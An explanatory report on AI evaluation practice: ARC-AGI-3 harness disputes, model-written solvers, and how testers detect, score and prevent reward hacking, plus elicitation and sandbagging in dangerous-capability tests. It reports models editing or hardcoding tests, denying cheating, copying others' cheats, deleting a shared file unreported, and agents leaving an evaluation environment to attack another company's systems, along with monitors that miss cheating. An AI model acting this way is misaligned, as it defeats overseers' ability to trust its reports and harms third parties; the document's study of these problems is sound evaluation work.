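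Each figure comes from a single run because ARC Prize does not average scores. The differences among the Provider Adapter's scores therefore mean very little, and they are not good evidence that Astra plays better at high effort than at maximum.

ARC Prize clearly changed its rules in September, but it is less clear whether it changed the original harness. Its *Leaderboard* page had no labels for harnesses in July, but by September its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defined two. The Standard harness looks like the March design under a new name, because according to the March prompt, the model's whole reply would already carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize did not say in its announcement whether it had kept the 175,000-character limit. There may have been earlier changes too, since Fox and colleagues describe ARC's reference agents as receiving only the last three to five boards, far fewer than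 175,000 characters would hold.

Officially allowing a company's own memory features, under a separate label, was definitely new. Code execution was still off by default, and the foundation promises to disclose any exception.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8, which mixes the two harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, assuming the Standard harness did not change between the two tests. OpenAI used the higher figure to announce an era of artificial general intelligence, while Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

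These are the main official scores of 2026. Those before September come from the single official harness of the time:

| Model | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
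| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | September | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter | December | 100% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Noqta, and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize changed its scoring in April (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), but this made little difference to the first three models. Their launch scores, as reported by Noqta, are within a quarter of a point of those in the table.

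Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8, with no announced change to the harness. Progress between models was therefore measurable through the minimal interface, even if the interface also held some of them back. It may not have held them all back equally. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the difference between the interfaces.

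### Whether memory belongs to the model

OpenAI argues that memory counts as part of the model because it trains and sells its models with their earlier reasoning available. A person in ARC's testing centre can also remember at move 50 what they suspected at move 10, and the foundation never proposed to prevent that. Neither of OpenAI's settings contains advice about grids, keys or puzzles, and a summary of a long conversation works the same way whether the subject is a game or a tax return. Such a summary is therefore not hand-engineered by the definition that applies to MineRL's if-then rules.

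The foundation argues that the Standard harness is fairer because scores are easier to compare when every model has the same interface. It also believes that a future general intelligence should manage without special memory features. A third reason, which the foundation emphasizes less, is transparency. Anyone can read the notes that a model carries forward in the Standard harness, but the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

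Chollet's distinction will also become harder to apply. It allows settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, and retained reasoning clearly qualifies because OpenAI already used it in ChatGPT. But a company that has seen a memory feature add 40 points to a famous benchmark has a strong incentive to tune the next version on long grid games. That version would still be available to every customer, but only the company would know what it had been tuned for.

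It is also unclear whether the Standard harness measures intelligence or familiarity with an odd way of working. The prompt states that the model's reply will carry over, but the wording published in April does not mention that its private reasoning will be discarded. A model trained to think in private and keep its replies short would therefore lose most of what it had worked out, without warning.

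One oddity in Astra's results fits this explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off and only 17.5 per cent at low effort, although some reasoning should improve the score. With reasoning off, the model has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of its thinking in private, where the harness discards it. The run without reasoning was also the most expensive of the 12, as one would expect if the model wrote long replies. This is only a guess based on two runs, and chance could account for some of the gap, since Fox and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of the same model.

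The Provider Adapter also raised Astra's score by 61 points with reasoning turned off. If that setting turns off all private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the gain would have to come from keeping a fuller record of the game. This suggests that private reasoning was not the main thing Astra lacked.

Writing useful notes is itself a skill, and Astra appears to be very good at it. It developed a shorthand for each game. In one, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" stood for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In another, it used a single line to record the turn, its position, the direction it faced and what it was carrying. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

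So the Standard score combines at least two abilities: working out a game and leaving oneself good instructions. The Provider Adapter's scores are a better guide to what Astra can do in practice. OpenAI sells the memory features as well as the model, and TNW itself acknowledges that any developer can use them, which weakens its objection that the 99.9 per cent belongs to "an assembled system" while OpenAI sells a model. The adapter's scores are less useful for comparing models, however, because they are almost at the maximum. All six effort settings score within about three points of one another with the adapter, but their scores span 45 points with the Standard harness.

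### Pokémon with fewer aids

The same dispute had already arisen over Pokémon, more publicly and less formally. In 2025, Anthropic streamed its Claude models playing *Pokémon Red*, and an independent developer, Joel Zhang, streamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini finished its game that May, while Claude had got stuck. Zhang warned viewers not to treat this as a contest between the models, because the two harnesses gave them different tools and information. For example, Gemini's supplied a map of explored areas and help planning routes.

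Pokémon runs had no organiser to forbid such aids, but the companies gradually gave them up because a win with fewer aids is more impressive. By 2026, OpenAI was citing a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that supplied only images of the screen. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had also beaten the game, with what it called a "minimal, vision-only harness".

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* raises the question of how Fable 5 could finish Pokémon, a long adventure game, with so little help and still not complete all the ARC games. One likely reason is that people have been writing guides to Pokémon for decades, while ARC's hidden games have no guides. Even if a harness leaves out the Pokémon map, the model may still remember it.

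This also weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for suspecting the official harness. A model that finishes *FireRed* but fails at simpler puzzle games may have a bad harness, or it may have relied on what it already knew about *FireRed*. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better example. The card game came out after Sol's training data ended, and Sol beat a randomly generated daily challenge in it. Even there, Sol could draw on what it knew of the first game, and it played through Codex, OpenAI's full harness for programming. The evidence that OpenAI's suspicion was justified came from the rerun on ARC's own games, where only the memory settings changed.

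### Solvers that the model writes

A ban on human engineering does not cover tools the model builds itself. When ARC Prize tried Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could run code, the model built a separate set of tools for each game. In TU93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a navigation program called maze_solver.py. It added combat_solver.py after working out the combat rules and patrol_solver.py after meeting moving guards. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened on the board.

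These programs, like the ones Gemini's agents wrote for Minecraft, are full of fixed rules for one game, but no person wrote them. Astra also had to discover the game's rules by playing. In Chollet's theory, the programs record a skill that the system acquired during the test.

The foundation nevertheless keeps such results apart from its official scores because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This objection is separate from the one about hand-engineering. A program can search thousands of positions without a mistake, which no person can do in their head, so the tool gives the model an unfair advantage if the score is meant to compare it with a person. The tool matters much less if the score is meant to test whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the program is only as good as the rules the model has inferred.

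Several groups have tested how much people must contribute for a model to do this. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) instructed GPT-5.5 to write a Python simulator of each game, check the simulator against everything the model had seen so far, simplify it and use it to plan moves. The instructions contained nothing about any particular game. GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 per cent, in the same month that it scored 0.43 per cent on the official leaderboard. The leaderboard used different games, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap.

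The idea of a simulator came from a person, though, and under the March rule such advice could count as domain-specific. A second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), removed the advice piece by piece. The first version of the agent, which had the least advice, only had to describe the game in words. The second also had to maintain a simulator. The third received regular prompts to simplify it, and the fourth also had to reproduce every recorded board exactly, using checking programs that Rodionov supplied. All four could write and run code at any time.

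| Model and effort | Words only | Simulator | With simplifying | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The full set of instructions scored highest in every row, but in the last row it beat the version with no simulator by only two points. Requiring only a simulator lowered the score in three of the four rows. Using a better model with more time to think made a bigger difference, raising the words-only version's score from 34.2 to 72.5 per cent. Rodionov ran each combination once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The trend still suggests that such human-written instructions help less as models improve, because a strong model writes the programs it needs without being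 told to.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the words-only version completed every level of every public game and used 41 per cent fewer moves than the human baseline. On the same 25 games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness, 38.3 per cent with its memory restored, and about 99 per cent with code and Rodionov's full instructions. The limits on moves were not identical, but tools evidently mattered at least as much as memory. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web searches, but could not rule out that Sol, which was released after the public games, had seen them in training.

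Fox and colleagues measured the value of the tools more directly. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1 per cent when it could only read the log of its past moves. A text search raised this to 27.2 per cent, Python to 38.3 and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2. With all the tools but no log, it scored 24.0 per cent. At least for this model, memory and code therefore helped much more together than either did alone.

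Rodionov's original harness, whose prompt runs to about 600 lines, scored 45.1 per cent, while PRO-LONG, with a 30-line prompt, scored 41.2 per cent. The original harness used almost six times as many tokens. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. PRO-LONG's prompt did not ask for a simulator, but GPT-5.5 wrote one anyway, searched for routes of more than 50 moves and got a perfect score in all five runs. Without the log, its average was 34.2 per cent.

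By the autumn, outside developers could get nearly perfect public scores from models that had done far worse officially. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent and wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. The company contrasts this score with the model's official 30.16 per cent and says its harness is the general one its customers use. But the official score comes from the semi-private games, and the published code borrows its log and tools from PRO-LONG, which researchers designed with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. The result confirms that Opus 5 can write its own solvers, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical customer's agent would do on a game nobody had studied.

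Human choices can shape even a harness that the model maintains for itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that keeps revising its own instructions and memory as it plays. For ARC-AGI-3, the developers made it revise them after every finished level and every lost game, and attach a confidence score from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed) to each memory. These practices are sensible for any agent exploring a new environment, but they also address the failures ARC Prize had found in May, when models stuck to wrong theories and learned nothing from finishing a level.

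A rule based only on who wrote the code will therefore miss some of the help and is hard to apply to the rest. It may be more useful to consider when the code was written and what its author had seen. Rodionov's agents started every game without notes or programs from earlier games and without any rules or solutions for the new one, so anything their programs contained about the game had to come from that playthrough or from the model's training. By contrast, the software company Agno gave a small model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing, and the small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 per cent. No person wrote those notes, but if they covered the games on which the small model was then tested, it started with the rules already worked out, just as it would have with a harness full of human advice.

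## When the model under test breaks the rules

MineRL's rules against hardcoding applied to people, who could ask an organiser about a doubtful case, appeal against a reviewer's objection and lose their place in the ranking. A language model that writes code during a test can also hardcode, even if nobody who built it wanted it to. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests try 7, 8 and 11. If the function returns true only for 7 and 11, it passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 13.

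The solvers that models wrote for ARC's games also contained fixed rules, but they worked only if the model had understood the game. A model can write the prime-number function without understanding primes. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Disqualification is less useful against a model. When Kaggle removed the winners of the pet-adoption contest, it still had everyone else's results, but a tester who removes a model loses the measurement the test was meant to produce. Contest reviewers also had only one program to read per entry. A model may follow the rules in nine runs and break them in the tenth, so testers have to check every run.

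### Tests that no honest program can pass

On an ordinary coding benchmark, a hardcoded answer and a real solution can both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates them by using tests that contradict the written task. A program that does what the task describes must fail, so any pass indicates a violation and an honest model scores zero.

ImpossibleBench uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. A language model altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected answer, so a function that should return 4, for example, had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added the wrong one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5.

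For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the known correct fix and on the unrepaired software. They discarded any task where either one passed, which removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check on the puzzles, which had no standard solutions.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 per cent of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Pass rates were much lower on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

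More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including writing special cases for the inputs they expected, which is hardcoding in the MineRL sense.

These rates do not show how often the models cheat on ordinary benchmarks, where they can also pass honestly. The easier a bug was to fix in the original benchmark, the more often the models cheated on its impossible version. One possible reason is that a model has to understand the software before it can find a way to cheat.

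*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in existing tasks so that a program can detect when a model has taken one. The tasks can still be solved without the shortcuts.

### Four definitions of cheating

Other testers look for cheating in tasks that a model can complete honestly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported findings from its own tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder reported the results in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The security company Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains what the tracker counts.

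| Tester | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the task | 49% (o3) to 54% (GPT-5) for three leading models on conflicting bug-fixing tasks |
| METR | Exploiting the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up, whether or not it works | 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks |
| AISI | Prohibited actions, and shortcuts or workarounds in place of the intended solution | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
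| Gray Swan | Interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstepping the agent's limits | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rates in different rows are not comparable because the sources count different behavior. Gray Swan's definition covers harm that has nothing to do with passing a test. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. METR counted runs in which o3 tried to read an answer file that did not exist, though METR was unsure whether that was cheating.

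The measured rate of reward hacking depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the definition. Reward hacking by o3 was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the difference between the benchmarks may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks were also harder and used different software around the model.

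Gray Swan averages its rates over 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. If every scenario had only one variant, Astra's 0.8 per cent would be a single run out of 125. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 per cent is not a whole number of runs out of 125, so some scenarios must have had more runs, but the lowest rates still probably rest on very few cases. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate is 4.1 per cent. The tracker can therefore be used to distinguish Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it is a poor guide to small differences among the leading models.

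### Telling the model what not to do

Written instructions can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave the models the conflicting puzzles with four sets of instructions, all of which banned changes to the tests. With the two loosest sets, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. With the strictest, which told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent.

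Part of that drop comes from removing a contradiction. The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest instructions did not conflict, so o3's 33 per cent rate under them is better evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than the higher rates.

METR had much less success with instructions. It ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts and recorded whether the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The difference is only three runs, so it does not show that the request made such plans more common, but the request clearly didn't prevent them.

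Perhaps METR's requests were too general. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* specified the likely problem and what the model should do about it. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting models end a bug-fixing task by asking for human help. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. MineRL's entrants could always submit a weaker program or none at all, but a model that has to keep submitting until its program passes may have no honest alternative.

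Ambiguous rules cause trouble for models as they did for MineRL's entrants, who had to guess what "heavily" meant. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability" at chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. The first result is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra will break a rule it understands, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

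CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar faults in its own instructions. In one cybersecurity test, it told models not to look up additional information about a software vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It rewrote the rule to allow the source code and ban detailed analyses of the vulnerability. CAISI recommends that testers state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. Otherwise, a model that obeys an overly broad rule may score lower than one that ignores it.

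### Hiding the tests

Organisers of the ARC contests kept their test puzzles secret from entrants, and testers can also hide tests from a model. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests for the bug-fixing tasks, the pass rate on the impossible versions fell almost to zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass no longer proves that the model broke the rules when the tests are hidden.

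Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, since programmers normally use tests to find their mistakes. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped the models from editing the tests. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. But it did not stop models from writing special cases for tests they could still read.

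CAISI suggests adding hidden tests to the ones the model can see. The visible tests help the model find its mistakes, and the hidden ones check other values. For the prime-number function, a hidden test of 13 would expose the hardcoding.

Testers may also need to cut off outside sources. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, much as Kaggle runs ARC entries. For cybersecurity tests, it still allows software installation and a list of approved websites, because professionals use such resources and a complete ban would make the tests less realistic.

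An agent with restricted access still has a reason to look for the scoring method. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their evaluation environment and attacked another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Reading the transcripts

MineRL's reviewers usually saw only the finished code. Testers of a language model also have the transcript, a record of the model's messages and actions, which can show how it arrived at its answer. In 2025, METR often found o3's transcripts easy to interpret because the model openly described what it was doing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time.

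However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models in AISI's tests denied cheating when asked. AISI therefore reads transcripts manually to stop cheating from inflating its published scores. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results.

Reading every run in full takes too long when agents work for hours, so testers use other models to pick out suspicious runs. Zhong and colleagues tested these reviewing models on known violations. The reviewers caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the puzzles, but on the bug-fixing tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42 to 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. In one case that Opus 4 missed, a model had made a program prefer outdated settings, the opposite of what the task required, and explained that this kept the program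 compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

CAISI found that reviewers were more reliable when they knew the intended solution and had examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It combines the judgements of several models, and people confirmed the cases it reported. METR compared two methods on an earlier model's runs: inspecting unusually high scores and using a language model as a reviewer. Together, the methods found five cases of cheating, but only two were found by both. Reported rates of cheating are therefore likely to be too low.

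Punishing a violation may not deter others either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Even when the record labelled the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. A tester who leaves a rejected cheat in a shared record may therefore teach the next agent how to cheat, whereas a contest organiser can hope that disqualifying one team will warn the others. It is safer to remove the record or keep the agents apart.

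### Scoring the runs that broke the rules

Once testers have found the violations, they must decide how to count them. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each. It follows the rules in 70 runs, passing 50 and failing 20, and breaks them in the other 30, passing 20 and failing 10.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the violations | 70 / 100 | 70% |
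| Count them as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Drop only those that passed | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
| Drop all of them | 50 / 70 | 71.4% |

Counting violations as failures makes sense if the score is meant to measure how often the model does acceptable work. This may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those 30 tasks within the rules. Its score would then have been between 50 per cent, if it had solved none of them, and 80 per cent, if it had solved them all.

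Dropping the runs in which the model broke the rules assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. This overestimates the model if it cheats mainly when it cannot find a solution, and underestimates it if it takes shortcuts on easy tasks. In this example, dropping those runs gives the model a higher score than counting the passes it got by cheating.

CAISI recommends discarding violations when they are rare and counting them as failures when they are common. If a model honestly passed 50 of 100 runs and broke the rules in one other, discarding that run would give a score of 50.5 per cent and counting it as a failure would give 50 per cent, so the choice would hardly matter. With 30 violations, the choice can change a ranking. A second model that honestly passed 60 of 100 runs would beat the first by ten points if violations counted as failures. If 20 of the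 first model's 30 violations were passes and the testers dropped only those, the second model would lose by 2.5 points. METR does something close to this when it excludes successful reward hacks from its published results.

Publishing the four counts separately lets readers calculate any of these scores. Testers should also say how they looked for violations. If a reviewer caught only 12 of the 20 dishonest passes, the other eight would still count as passes and raise the stricter score from 50 to 58 per cent. Testers can narrow the remaining uncertainty by closing the loopholes and running the 30 affected tasks again.

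## Rules for measuring progress and rules for measuring danger

Most of the rules described so far guard against scores that are too high. But when a test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network, a score that is too low can do more harm. A model might fail the test with a minimal prompt but pass it with good tools. A criminal who obtains the model will use the tools, so a tester who leaves them out will underestimate the danger.

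Progress benchmarks therefore restrict human help, while tests for dangerous capabilities need to supply it. Testers call this work elicitation.

| | Progress benchmark | Test for dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the system learn or work out by itself? | What could a determined user get it to do? |
| More harmful error | Human help inflates the score | Weak elicitation hides an ability |
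| Hand-built prompts, tools and harnesses | Restrict them | Supply what a realistic user could build |
| Budget | The same for every model | As much as a realistic user could afford |
| Refusals | Normally count as failures | Remove them or work around them |
| Training on the test's answers | Ban it | Ban it |

The last row is the same for both because a model that has memorised the answer to a hacking exercise, or gets it from its harness, cannot necessarily attack a real network. Like ARC Prize's harness that replays human moves, a hacking harness with the whole attack written into it would measure only its author's skill, and someone who already knew the attack would hardly need the model.

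### What testers and regulators ask for

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives three reasons to test an improved version of a model. Someone may steal the model, or download it if it is public, and train it further. If the company offers it widely, users will try many approaches that the testers did not. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is less likely to work when testers try to bring that ability out.

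The procedure uses two sets of tasks. Testers improve the prompts, tools and training on a development set, then score the model on a test set. Machine learning contests often work this way too, but METR handles failures very differently:

| Failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
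| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the development set, but lets it stand on the test set |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | May treat it either way |

A contest organiser would not give an entrant points for a run that crashed, but METR allows testers to credit a model for one because an attacker could fix the bug. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly class failures as spurious. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method.

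AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its own researchers. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and record what did not work so colleagues do not repeat it. They also consider which attackers could use each technique, since attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. AISI admits that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

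The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes similar demands for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their elicitation must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools and software that ordinary customers are likely to use with it. A company that sells its model inside a coding agent could not comply by testing it without tools.

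The Code also requires that testers have adequate resources. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower the score. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Companies must normally also bring in independent outside testers.

Under the Code, elicitation must also minimise the risk that a model will detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This risk did not arise with contest entrants, because they wanted to win.

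The Code's glossary does not define a misuse actor, so companies may have different actors in mind. For a separate purpose, protecting a model from theft, the glossary describes an attacker with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and the skills of about ten experienced professionals. A company that prepared for such an attacker would have to do far more elicitation than one that imagined a lone amateur, and might get a very different result.

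According to the European Commission, the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and signing is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026.

Companies' practices have varied. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) called Meta's elicitation very poor and said that xAI and Amazon seemed to be doing no such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published reports with the Code's requirement. The measures it found include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

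### How much elicitation adds

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They raised the token budget, had the model summarise long conversations, and let it submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted every task ten times, five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that testers commonly use:

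| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

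The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks, but from a starting budget of only one million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

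These scores can also be too generous. A model received credit if any of its answers was right, even when nothing showed which one. Someone who wanted to use the right answer would have to pick it out. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Counting any success is more reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

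In cybersecurity, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' 80 per cent time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. This time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in an earlier post.

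AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who had stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

The evidence on better harnesses is mixed. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on office work in simulated workspaces. Without written guidance on the tasks and tools, GPT-5.4 completed 30 per cent of tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. With full guidance, the top five models scored between 53 and 63 per cent, so the guidance affected scores more than the choice among those models did.

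In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), however, the same two commercial harnesses did no better than METR's own general ones. METR resampled its results to estimate the effect of chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its result.

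Different starting points may explain the difference in results. The unguided *ClawsBench* agents lacked basic information about their surroundings, and 39 to 65 per cent of their runs ended within three steps. METR's harnesses already worked well, so there was less to fix.

### One model, two scores and a threshold

Suppose a company tests its models on 100 hidden hacking tasks. It has decided that a model that solves at least half of them needs extra safeguards before release. These are invented scores for an old model and a new one:

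| | Minimal harness, 2.5 million tokens per task | Best available harness and tools, 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 38% |
| New model | 32% | 61% |

The first column supports a claim of progress, because the new model solved 12 more tasks with the same minimal help. It does not support releasing the model without safeguards, even though 32 per cent is well below the threshold. The threshold concerns what a user could obtain, so the company should use the 61 per cent score. With 100 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval around that score runs from about 51 to 71 per cent, so the model is probably above the threshold.

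Comparing the elicited score with the old model's 20 per cent overstates progress. The new model would appear three times as good, though much of the difference comes from the harness, tools and budget. Readers made this mistake when they compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an older model's 7.8 per cent.

The company should publish different details with each score:

| | With the minimal score | With the elicited score |
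|---|---|---|
| Harness | The full prompt, and whether every model had the same one | Who built it, how much work it took and whether they tuned it to this model |
| Tools | Any that the provider runs behind its own interface | All of them, and whether an attacker could get them |
| Budget | Tokens and attempts per task | The same, and whether the score was still rising at the limit |
| Tuning on public tasks | Whether anyone used them to train the model or write the prompt | Separate scores on public and hidden tasks |

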